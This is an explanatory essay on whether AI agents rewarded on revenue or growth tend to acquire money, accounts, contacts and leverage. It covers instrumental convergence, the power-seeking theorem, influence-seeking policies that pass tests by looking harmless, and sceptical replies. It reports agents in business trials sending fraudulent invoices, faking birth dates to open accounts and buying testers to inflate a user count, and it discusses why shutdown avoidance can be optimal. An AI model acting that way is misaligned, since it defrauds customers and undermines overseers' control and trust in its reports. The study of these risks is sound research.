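# Influence-seeking and resource acquisition by AI agents rewarded on revenue or growth

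## What a revenue or growth reward is, and what counts as seeking influence

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to software tools, that pursues a task by taking actions such as sending emails, placing orders, writing code and spending money. A firm can train or instruct such an agent to raise a business metric such as revenue, profit, user count or sales meetings. Money, accounts, contacts and leverage over other people help with almost any of these metrics, so some researchers expect agents pursuing them to acquire such resources by default, perhaps without limit. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. Others expect nothing worse than pushy sales habits, and still others think that competitors, contracts and courts will restrain the agents.

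### How a business number becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, the trainer records a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make behaviour that preceded high rewards more likely. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) contrasts this with imitation, an older method in which people supply target outputs and the algorithm makes those outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning uses no target outputs. Each output x receives a single number, R(x), and the algorithm looks for the weights that give the highest expected value of R(x). R can come from a rater's opinion of the agent's behaviour or from what happened in the world, such as sales made. The second kind is an outcome reward.

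A recent experiment shows how this works with profit. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a freely downloadable model, to do the buying for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler. Each morning the model reads sales records and supplier quotes, orders stock, and decides whether to buy expensive emergency supplies for restaurant customers whose deliveries would otherwise fall short. After 90 days the simulator computes the change in the value of the business.

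Training started from saved mornings late in the quarter. From one such morning, the model played out the remaining days four times, with the same history and the same random events, and the researchers compared each final profit with that of an earlier run by another model. A continuation scored 1 if it beat the earlier run and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average score from each score and divided the result by that average. With one winner in four, the winner gets +3 and each loser gets −1. With two winners, the values are +1 and −1. If all four win or all four lose, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing. A positive value raises, and a negative value lowers, the probability of the text the model produced in that continuation, which covers 5 to 30 simulated mornings.

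In one group, the earlier run that the continuations had to beat lost $3,632. Two of the four continuations lost less ($2,725 and $2,883), and they had ordered 1,364 and 956 kilograms of produce in the first three days. The other two ordered 667 and 642 kilograms and lost slightly more than the earlier run. So the update favoured heavier early ordering, along with everything else the two better runs did, because the algorithm had no information about which actions reduced the losses. If one of those runs had also opened a spare bank account or threatened a supplier, the update would have reinforced that too. Over many runs, the effect on habits that contribute nothing should average out, but training will keep reinforcing any habit that helps.

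The effect in this case was small. The trained model still lost $4,495 a quarter on a business it hadn't been trained on, $1,489 less than the untrained model, with a standard error of $1,133. But training consisted of only four updates, so the result is weak evidence of what longer profit training would do.

How the trainer converts dollars into a score also matters. Under the yes-or-no rule, beating the earlier run by ten dollars scores the same as beating it by ten thousand. An objective is open-ended if more always scores higher, so a profit reward of this kind is not open-ended. Bansal and colleagues also tried rewarding raw dollars, and the share of runs that finished properly fell from 100% to 69%. They think a plausible reason is that a crashed run counted as a $65,000 loss, which made any run that didn't crash look very good by comparison.

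Companies already train AI on business metrics, though with much narrower systems. At Meta, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a scoring model on pairs of past adverts that differed only in their wording, using clicks per view to determine which was better. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write high-scoring text, with penalties for length and for straying too far from the starting model. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, click-through rates were 6.7% higher than with a model trained only to imitate good adverts. Meta's advertisers ultimately want purchases, but these are so rare that the signal is very noisy, so the training used clicks instead.

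Zhang (2026), in *SalesLoop*, trained directly on sales. The system ranks potential customers for the sales staff of a maker of electric and hybrid cars, waits 30 days to see who commits to buy, and updates. Its reward for each customer is

R = y × 1/log₂(r + 1) × (1 − τ/30)

where y is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, r is the customer's place in the ranking, and τ is the number of days the sale took. A customer at the top of the list who commits after 15 days is worth 0.5, and one at place 1,000 with the same delay about 0.05. Over 160 days, sales conversions rose by 4.7% in one regional market and 8.7% in another.

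Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a system is already able to do. One of these systems writes adverts and the other sorts a list, so neither could seek influence in any interesting sense. The worry is about agents that can spend money, send email and browse the web.

### Trained rewards and prompted goals

So far, most agents with a bank card have been instructed to make money, with no training on profit. *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation in which a model operates 20 vending machines for 180 days, opens with the objective "Maximize net assets at the end of the run." Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranks models by the bank balance of a simulated vending business after a year. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models received $300 of real money, a computer, and the directive to "make as much money as possible". The scores in these tests are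 not rewards in the technical sense, because they are not used to update the models' weights.

When a model is prompted to make money, that instruction competes with its earlier training, which for commercial models includes a good deal of training to be honest and follow rules. Such trials show how current models interpret an order to make money, but they are a poor guide to what thousands of updates on revenue would do to a model. Prompting may understate the problem, since the earlier restraint is still intact. It may also overstate it, because "as much as possible" is a blunt instruction, and a steady profit reward that counted refunds and lost customers might train away some of the resulting recklessness. Most of the evidence on business agents concerns prompted goals, so it is weaker evidence about agents trained on revenue. Even in the wholesaler study, 16 leading models worked from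 the prompt alone, in 859 simulated quarters, and only one small model had any training on profit.

Many agents keep notes, and an agent that records which emails brought in orders, then sends more like them, is a borderline case because it adapts to a business number without any change to its weights. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, count this as reinforcement learning too, since on their definition adaptation "may happen by any means". In practice, deleting the notes removes what the agent learned from them, whereas anything learned in the weights stays with the model when it moves to another job.

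### Who has proposed such signals

Silver and Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, wrote the most prominent essay arguing for outcome rewards. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, because the agent can then never find a strategy better than the expert can recognise. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which are signals that arise from the environment. Their many candidates include profit, sales and income, as well as exam results, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels.

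They propose a reward function that combines several signals according to the user's goal and adjusts to the user's satisfaction, so that people can gradually correct a bad reward instead of leaving an agent to pursue profit unsupervised. They suggest that signs of human concern would change the reward well before an AI turned the whole Earth into paperclips, as in the old thought experiment. They add that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, and that agents acting over long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene. Whether the correction comes in time seems to depend on how visible the problem is. A user can easily report that a fitness plan is exhausting, but the owner of a business whose agent is quietly locking in suppliers may see only good results and report satisfaction.

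Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft's AI division, proposed replacing Turing's conversation test with an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months (Suleyman, 2023, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*). The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, while a human approved various points, opened the bank account and signed the papers. In the terms used here, this is a prompted goal with a ceiling, because the AI passes once it reaches $1 million. Suleyman wrote that an AI that could do this would also be able to "lobby, sell, manufacture, hire, plan", and he thought a pause would likely be necessary before anyone released one. He added the word "legally" when he restated the test in January 2026, as Agarwal (2026) reported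 in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. In the nearest attempt so far, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models started 15 real businesses with $1,000 each. All 15 lost money, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

### What an agent can acquire

An AI agent generally owns nothing in law. The money and contracts belong to its principal, the person or firm it acts for, so the agent's resources here are the ones it can use.

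The plainest case is money, as when a pricing agent lets cash build up in the firm's account well past what stock, wages and tax require. Accounts, credentials and computing power let an agent act, and keep acting when someone cuts off part of its access. An outreach agent acquires such a resource if it registers ten spare email addresses in case the provider blocks its main one. Contacts, the people an agent can reach, are another resource. In the seven-model trial, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from threads on the forum Hacker News.

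Leverage is a hold over a particular counterparty, such as control of its supplies or a credible threat. A purchasing agent gains leverage over a rival by booking the entire output of a small component maker on which the rival also depends. Unlike money, which can buy things from anyone willing to sell, leverage works on only one party, but it can work even if that party does not want to deal. Influence-seeking is broader and covers any gain in the ability to change what other people, firms or agents do. A software agent can gain influence over its customers without threatening them by moving their records into a format only its own firm can read.

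Ordinary businesses do all of these things, so acquisition alone is weak evidence of influence-seeking. Two tests help to sort the cases: whether the agent gathered more than its task needs (the excess test), and whether it keeps what it gathered for later use that nobody has specified (the reserve test).

An open-ended objective such as "make as much money as possible" sets no point at which an agent has too much, so the excess test needs a standard from elsewhere. A workable one is what a competent person in the same job would hold. Bansal and colleagues had such a standard in their simulation, a fixed buying rule that orders enough to cover customers' orders, the wait for delivery and a buffer of a day and a half. All nine of the models whose purchases they examined closely bought less than the rule did, by 5% to 42% in weight, and the runs that bought less also tended to earn less. This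 is the opposite of hoarding, though the finding covers only perishable vegetables.

The reserve test has a different weakness. Every prudent firm would fail it, because firms keep cash for purposes nobody has specified yet. The trained wholesaler model's spare funds fell to a low of $1,177, against $4,659 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and in 5 of 12 quarters it could not pay for emergency supplies it had promised to cover. A larger reserve would have been good management. The two tests should therefore be used together, and a case becomes worrying when an agent holds much more than the job requires and has no stated use for the excess. Checking for a stated use usually means reading the agent's notes and reasoning, which are an incomplete record of why it acted.

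An earlier trial with one agent, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, illustrates the distinction. An agent with the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now" opened an account with a user-testing service, created a virtual payment card, and looked for another bank route when the card failed. Every step served to pay a single bill of $99.50, and the card worked with only one merchant. The agent had a specific use for everything it obtained, although a list of its actions could sound like an attempt to gather financial access.

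### Dishonesty is a separate matter

The agent spent the $99.50 on 50 testers, with an incentive for them to buy the firm's own app, to raise the user count. That is cheating, and it left the agent with less money than before.

Dishonesty and influence-seeking often occur in the same trials, but they should be counted separately. Suppose an agent tells a customer that a job will cost $400, knowing that the bill will be $600. The lie brings in an extra $200 but otherwise lets the agent do nothing it couldn't do before, and if the customer complains in public, the agent can do less. In the seven-model trial, Qwen 3.8 did a cruder version of this when it sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. This fraud was aimed directly at the target number and built up no contacts or dependence that the agent could draw on later.

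Other lies do help a model gain access. In the trial of 15 businesses, Faisal reports, Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms to get an account. It also promised customers things it did not yet have in order to make a sale. Only the made-up birth dates bear on acquisition, and even there the result of the reserve test would depend on whether the model sought the account for a particular job.

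Influence-seeking can also be honest. The purchasing agent that books a component maker's whole output leaves its rival without components even if it signs the contract openly, pays on time and answers every question truthfully.

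## The case that open-ended economic rewards favour acquiring resources and influence

People worried about AI systems gathering resources before any AI could run a shop. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that the robot has a reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. Since nothing in its goal counts against theft, the robot will break into computers if that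 is easier than renting them.

This argument assumes an agent that consistently picks whatever action best serves its goal. Omohundro defends the assumption with an argument from economics in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A purchasing agent that prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each switch and end up where it started, and anyone who notices can keep collecting the fees. Competitors therefore push agents towards consistency. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that an agent loses little from such flaws if it never meets anyone who exploits them. But a business agent regularly deals with people who profit from its mistakes, so the assumption is safer for it than for most agents.

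Bostrom also named the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that an AI would always have some use for spare resources, such as faster computation, backups or defences, even if it lacked the desire for status, friends and influence that largely drives people to pile up wealth. Even an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to check that it had made 32, as long as it gave up nothing that mattered to its goal. A ceiling on the objective therefore weakens the incentive to acquire resources but doesn't quite remove it. For example, an AI taking Suleyman's $1 million test would have some reason to earn slightly more than $1 million in case of refunds.

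The incentive is much stronger when the reward has no ceiling. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the thesis for any open-ended preference that isn't "fundamentally satiable", and "as much money as possible" is one. However, Bostrom's conclusion about unlimited acquisition concerns a superintelligence with no serious rivals and technology for expanding with very little effort. Today's business agents fit his description of agents that lack such technology or compete with others of similar power, which he wrote may often find that acquiring more isn't worthwhile.

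### What the power theorem proves

These arguments were informal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a related result for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function R gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ.

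Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they take a probability distribution D over reward functions. For each R drawn from D, they find V*(s, γ), the highest total reward that an agent could expect if it started from state s. Then they average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over the draws. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The fraction in front converts the total reward over time into a reward per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

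Suppose an agent can sell its firm's only warehouse, which leads to one lasting outcome, or keep it, which leaves three open: storing stock there, letting the building to another firm, or turning it into a workshop. Let the reward for each outcome be an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. After a sale the agent gets whatever the single outcome pays, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. If it keeps the warehouse it can pick the best of three outcomes, and the best of three such numbers averages 3/4. (With two outcomes open, the figure would be 2/3.)

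POWER measures how well placed the agent is, but it doesn't determine which action is optimal. This example assumes the agent is patient enough that only the lasting outcome matters. There are four possible outcomes, each equally likely to carry the highest reward. Selling leads to only one of them, so it is optimal one time in four, and keeping the warehouse is optimal the other three times.

The general proof relies on symmetry and does not assume that the rewards are random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give the highest reward to the sale, and the other 18 give it to one of the outcomes that keeping the warehouse leaves open. Similarly, swapping the rewards for the sale and for storing stock turns any reward function that favours selling into one that favours keeping the warehouse. Every function that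 favours selling has a partner of this kind, so such functions can never be a majority. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the rearrangements of a reward function. They prove that the result holds in much larger environments, provided that one action's set of possible outcomes contains a copy of the other's.

The same argument applies to shutdown. A switched-off program is usually stuck in a single state, whereas a running program can still reach many others. So most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown when the goal is to maximize average reward over the long run. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings.

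Turner and colleagues conjecture, but their theorem does not prove, that optimal policies will accumulate resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1. They also caution that trained policies are rarely optimal, and they give a counterexample to the idea that more options are always better. One action leaves three outcomes available, and the other leaves only two of them. The first action has higher POWER, but it is a detour for most reward functions and has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish a thesis strong enough to support fears of catastrophe.

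A later result, in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), applies more directly to money. Tarsney treats each choice as making available a set of probability distributions over final outcomes. If one choice widens that set in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will make that choice, even if it carries a small enough risk of a bad outcome. Money, energy and computing power would count as power in this sense if they made an agent better at pursuing any goal. Tarsney admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization", since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, an agent that spends a month courting investors ends up with more money but gives up whatever else it could have done in that month.

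### Why revenue needs a different argument

The theorem is not much help with revenue, because it is about how many reward functions favour an action, and a firm that rewards revenue has already picked one. Turner and colleagues point out that their results also cover a single known reward function, but only in the sense that most rearrangements of it favour the action with more options. One rearrangement of a revenue reward would reward the agent for an empty order book. No firm would use it, so including it in the count doesn't help predict how an agent will behave when the reward is for actual sales.

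The case is simpler for revenue rewards and needs no averaging. A business agent is scored in money, which also buys the stock, advertising and labour that raise its score. Its incentive to acquire more therefore depends on what it could do with one more dollar.

Imagine a shop agent whose score is its bank balance at the end of the year. It has four projects that cost $1,000 each and would bring back $1,500, $1,200, $1,050 and $900. With a budget of $1,000, the agent takes the first project and can't afford the second. Another $1,000 would turn into $1,200, so the agent gains by getting it, even from a lender who charges 10% interest. A third $1,000 would bring back $1,050, so it is worth getting if the money is free but not at 10% interest. The fourth project loses money, so the agent should skip it.

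Let F(B) be the highest final balance the agent can reach with a starting budget B. The budget is a binding limit when F′(B), the return on one more dollar, is greater than 1. Borrowing at an interest rate i pays as long as F′(B) > 1 + i. If the reward counts revenue and ignores costs, the agent has reason to keep spending beyond that point, because even spending a dollar to bring in 50 cents of sales raises its score.

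The shop agent has no use for more than $3,000 as working capital. But its balance is its score, so an extra $1,000 that costs it nothing still raises its score by $1,000, however rich it already is. Once it runs out of good projects, the agent no longer needs more money to invest, but it still has a reason to acquire money for the score. How soon the projects run out depends on the business. A village shop runs out quickly, while an agent that can open new lines of trade in any country may not run out for years, and if it can reinvest its earnings, its budget compounds in the meantime.

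The timing of returns matters too. If scoring ends after 90 days, a machine that takes two years to pay for itself is a waste of money. Discounting has a milder effect than a deadline, as a footnote by Bostrom helps to show. An agent that discounts the future at a steady rate doesn't stop investing at some distant date, because discounting shrinks the cost of an investment made then by the same factor as its payoff. However, heavy discounting rules out projects with a long wait between the cost and the payoff.

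An agent with a prompted goal has to see for itself that more capital would help, whereas an agent trained on a reward can learn to acquire capital without that reasoning. Training updates reinforce the behaviour that earns more reward, as happened with heavier early ordering in the wholesaler experiment.

The budget argument alone predicts ordinary investment. Any competent shopkeeper would reason the same way and take out the same loan. To predict that an agent will gather accounts, contacts and leverage over people, the argument has to extend to things other than money.

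### Accounts, contacts and leverage

Omohundro's "resource balance principle" holds that an efficient system divides its resources so that the last unit spent on each use contributes equally. If another hour spent on finding contacts brings in more than another hour spent on serving customers, the agent should shift time towards contacts until the two are equal. An agent therefore has a reason to acquire a non-monetary resource whenever that resource is scarce enough that an hour spent acquiring it earns more than an hour spent on anything else. Whether accounts, contacts or leverage are ever that scarce depends on facts outside this argument.

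The argument applies to accounts, credentials and computing power only with the added assumption that limited access is holding the agent back. Suppose an email provider limits an outreach agent to 500 messages a day, and the thousandth message would still reach a buyer. A second account then raises sales, unless the provider notices and closes both. If only 300 people could want the product, the second account is useless. The argument for keeping spare accounts also assumes that the agent expects an interruption and can limit the damage by preparing for it. The argument for resisting shutdown relies on the same assumption. An agent that is off makes no sales, but if nobody ever switches it off during training, no reward reinforces avoiding shutdown.

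Contacts add nothing to a revenue score until they buy something. The argument that a revenue reward favours collecting them therefore assumes that enough of them will buy before the scoring ends, and that approaching them doesn't put them off. A list of 10,000 addresses may be worth a lot to an agent with a year to work through it but almost nothing to one scored on this week's sales.

The case for seeking leverage requires the most assumptions, because the value of leverage depends on how others respond. Booking a component maker's whole output is profitable only if the rival can't buy elsewhere, can't wait, and won't retaliate, and if the advantage is worth more than the components cost. Moving customers' records into a format that only one firm can read is profitable only if the customers don't anticipate the lock-in, since those who do will ask for a discount or go to another supplier.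 These conditions hold in some markets, so the argument can still work, but it depends on how easily rivals and customers can find alternatives as well as on the reward.

The budget argument is therefore strongest for money, fairly good for accounts and contacts when the agent has plenty of time, and weakest for leverage. This is a problem for people who hold this view, because they worry most about leverage over people.

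### How training could select for influence itself

So far, the agent has sought resources to raise the revenue or growth it is rewarded for. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described this possibility and then a stranger one. In the first, agents pursue the profit they are rewarded for, which society uses as a stand-in for value to customers. As trial and error gets more powerful, he expects the most profitable methods to become mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.

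In the second, training produces an agent that has influence as its own aim. Christiano compares such agents to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and "companies obsessed with growth", all of which tend to expand unless something holds them back. Training tries a huge number of policies and keeps those that score well. Once policies understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will also score well, because good performance is a good way to gain influence. For example, a firm gives its best-selling agent more accounts, a bigger budget and more customers. Suppose two versions of a sales agent each close 100 deals, one because deals are its goal and the other because deals win it wider access. If the reward counts only deals, both receive the same reward, so training does not favour the first.

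Christiano argues that influence-seeking policies might arise fairly often because many different aims would lead an agent to seek influence, while the aim its trainers intended is a single narrow target. But he notes that training changes policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right aim before any policy is clever enough to benefit from the wrong one. He didn't know how often influence-seeking policies would appear, though he found it "very plausible" that they would by default.

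A revenue reward plausibly both encourages and discourages influence-seeking. It directly rewards skill at getting customers and suppliers to do things, so an agent trained on it will get better at gaining influence whatever its aim. But pursuing influence that doesn't lead to sales before the end of the run uses up time and money, so training updates will tend to remove that behaviour. An influence-seeking agent could survive training only if its aim barely reduced sales during training, and such an agent would look like a good employee. Christiano thinks that early influence-seekers would mostly gain influence by being useful and looking harmless, and that testing for good behaviour could simply teach them to pass the test.

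That makes the hypothesis hard to check from a sales record, which would look much the same either way. The argument shows that rewarding outcomes doesn't rule out such agents, but not how common they would be.

### When the market does the selecting

Influence-seeking could also spread even if no single agent aims for it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software companies selling a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so almost every firm adopts it. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and robot manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing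 from outside.

Each firm's objective is then roughly to maximise production, or more precisely, whatever objective emerged from tuning its software for productive business practices. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, it is hard to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the firms are working against them, they can't stop the firms because they depend on them too much. The firms then use up the farmland, water and air that humans need.

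Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks and regulators trying to keep up. In the last version, some countries relax their rules to attract the automated firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow or lose significance. Every version ends the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure that persists regardless of which firms are involved. If one firm holds back, others take its place. Making one company's AI safe would therefore not be enough, so Critch also wants institutions that reduce the pressure to compete.

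For agents with revenue rewards, Critch's story adds selection between firms to the selection within training. Even if most owners built restrained agents, the owners of acquisitive ones would gain market share, provided that acquisition is profitable. This selection would work as well with prompted goals as with trained rewards, because it depends only on firms' results. But the story is an illustration, with no estimate of how likely it is, and it depends on customers, courts and governments failing one after another for years. Economists more often think of competition as stopping a firm from gaining too much power, while Critch's story depends on competition helping the automated firms as a group to gain it.

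### What the view predicts

If these arguments are right, acquisition should increase with an agent's horizon, the period over which it is scored. A contact who will buy in the spring is useful to an agent scored on a year's sales but not to one scored on today's. The budget argument also implies that, within a single run, an agent scored on its final cash balance should build up stock, equipment and contacts early, then stop investing and sell what it can as the end approaches. Its score can't explain why it would keep gathering supplier contacts in the last week.

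Acquisition should also increase with capability. Bostrom argued that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which intermediate goals would help it, and Christiano's influence-seekers need a detailed understanding of the world before their strategy works. The simulated wholesalers that bought less stock than a simple rule would have are consistent with this if they underbought because they planned badly. In that case, better models should first buy as much as the rule would and then, given enough time and freedom to act, acquire more than the job needs. If they only match the rule, that would be evidence against the stronger claim that such rewards lead to acquisition without limit.

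The last factor is freedom of action. Turner and colleagues expect richer environments to create stronger incentives to seek power, though they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which no agent running a shop has. Short of that, an agent with a bank card, an email account and permission to sign contracts should acquire more than the same model without them. The three factors also depend on each other, so an agent with a ten-year horizon and an excellent grasp of the business should still acquire almost nothing if it is only allowed to write adverts.

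## The case that the conclusion does not follow

Almost everyone agrees that money is useful, but sceptics deny that we can infer from this how an agent will behave, or that it will do harm. Most of their arguments address the larger worry that advanced AI will seek power over humanity, and only some of them also apply to agents rewarded on revenue.

### From useful to harmful

Thorstad starts from an argument in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In this argument, powerful AI agents will become affordable, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Giving these agents the right aims will be much harder than making them look good enough to deploy. Some agents with the wrong aims will seek power over people, and their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control, which would be a catastrophe.

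Thorstad disputes the middle of this argument, which relies on instrumental convergence. He argues that the thesis combines three separate claims: that some things, such as money, would help with many goals; that many intelligent agents will pursue those things; and that they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. People usually argue for the first claim and assume the other two. Thorstad wants his monthly salary but doesn't want to rule the world. He has plenty of uses for more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because agents have more than one goal, and he also cares about other people and the law.

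He reconstructs the usual way of filling the gap as an argument with two premises:

- People will soon deploy many misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals that people wouldn't want them to have.
- Misaligned agents will pursue some things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Thorstad objects that the premises rely on different kinds of misalignment. An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, and it would be no surprise if firms deployed such agents, but it has no reason to overthrow anyone. The argument requires agents that would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve their goals. The known failures are much milder and often involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then collected keys while ignoring the chests. Thorstad thinks language models understand too much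 to make such mistakes. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and it refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up the research.

That answer is weak evidence because it shows that the model can state what it should do, but not how it would act after thousands of updates that reward sales. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers false invoices in the seven-model trial, even though it could presumably have explained why invoice fraud is wrong.

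Carlsmith has a better reply to the bank example. Most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because it isn't worth the effort to them, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People seek little power partly because they are about as capable as their peers, face laws and social pressure, and are restrained by their ethics. An agent that could gain power more easily would need values at least as firm to show the same restraint. For a business agent built on a language model, much depends on how well its earlier training in honesty and rule-following survives the training on revenue.

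Thorstad also uses catastrophe as his threshold, which is far higher than the question about business agents requires. An agent that cornered a town's flour supply would harm people without coming close to disempowering humanity. His paper gives good reasons to want separate evidence for that smaller worry, but few reasons to dismiss it.

Thorstad's objection to the power theorem applies more directly. The theorem favours staying switched on because shutdown is a single state, so he replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Counting outcomes now favours going to Dreamland. If agents would really go there, we have an easy way to stop them. If they would treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour. Which differences between states matter depends on what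 the agent is after. For example, if the agent with a warehouse could paint the building any of 50 colours before selling it, the count would favour selling, but an agent that cares about money would ignore the colours.

### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He assigns a random number to every way the world could turn out, representing how much the agent wants it. He draws the numbers independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average.

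On these assumptions, if an agent makes a single decision, any two of its options are equally likely to beat each other. Seizing a supplier is as likely to be better than leaving it alone as the reverse. With three or more options, some are more likely than others to be the best, but what matters is how much they leave to chance. If P(W) is the probability that an action leads to outcome W, Gallow's measure is

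√(sum of P(W)² over all outcomes)

An action with only one possible outcome scores 1, and an action with four equally likely outcomes scores 1/2. When an action could lead to many outcomes, the ones the agent likes and dislikes tend to cancel out, so the action is less often the best option and less often the worst. This bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The result also holds only if the random numbers follow the same bell curve.

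He finds two more biases, towards keeping one's current desires and towards choices that lead to further choices, but none towards acquiring resources. Even the bias towards further choices can work against survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because that path contains more choices.

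The assumption that desires for different outcomes are independent is hard to accept. An agent that wants $10,000 in the bank on a rainy day will almost certainly want it on a sunny day too. Comparing plans two at a time can also hide what good plans have in common. Suppose an agent has ten plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine begin with raising money. Any two plans are evenly matched, but there is a 90% chance that the best one begins with raising money. Gallow's bias towards further choices works in a similar way, so his results are compatible with agents converging on resources wherever most plans need them.

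But a firm that rewards revenue isn't picking desires at random. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task, and then sets the point aside. We can therefore learn little about an agent rewarded on revenue from his theorems or, for much the same reason, from the power theorem.

Gallow's distinction between having something and pursuing it is more useful here. He might achieve more of his aims if he were a billionaire, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

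Money is a partial exception when it is also the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. An owner wants profit for what it can buy, but a profit reward scores the agent on the money itself. That makes it easier to conclude that the agent will pursue money, but not that it will pursue contacts or leverage.

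### How little power a small shop offers

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis, but he distinguishes three versions of it that differ in strength. He imagines a random agent, whose goals come from a process that favours no outcome over another, choosing between a more and a less powerful position. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to.

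The grade of convergence depends on what "more powerful" means. If one position offers everything the other does plus something extra, power is strictly convergent, because the extra option sometimes helps and never hurts. Only an expansion of options in every direction, as in Tarsney's idealised picture of money, makes power absolutely convergent. Few real choices are that simple, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can reliably predict what a random agent will choose.

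A version of his example with four outcomes shows why. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The other path lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one takes the first path, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome takes the second path, for a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So neither path gives more power in general, and the same is true when a shopkeeper chooses between insuring the stock and spending the same money on a product that might become a hit.

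The problem disappears near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because almost every agent would prefer that to almost anything else. A shop is far from having such power, since its landlord can end the lease and its suppliers can refuse an order. Tarsney writes that in a world with many powers of similar strength, convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how agents will behave.

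This matters less for a shop agent than it might seem, because its owner knows what the reward is. A narrow objective can also reduce how much power an agent needs. If bread accounts for most of a village shop's revenue, an exclusive contract with the only baker gives the agent control over most of what affects its score. That contract might be nearly as attractive to the agent as absolute power, although the agent would control nothing else in the village.

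### What training never reinforced

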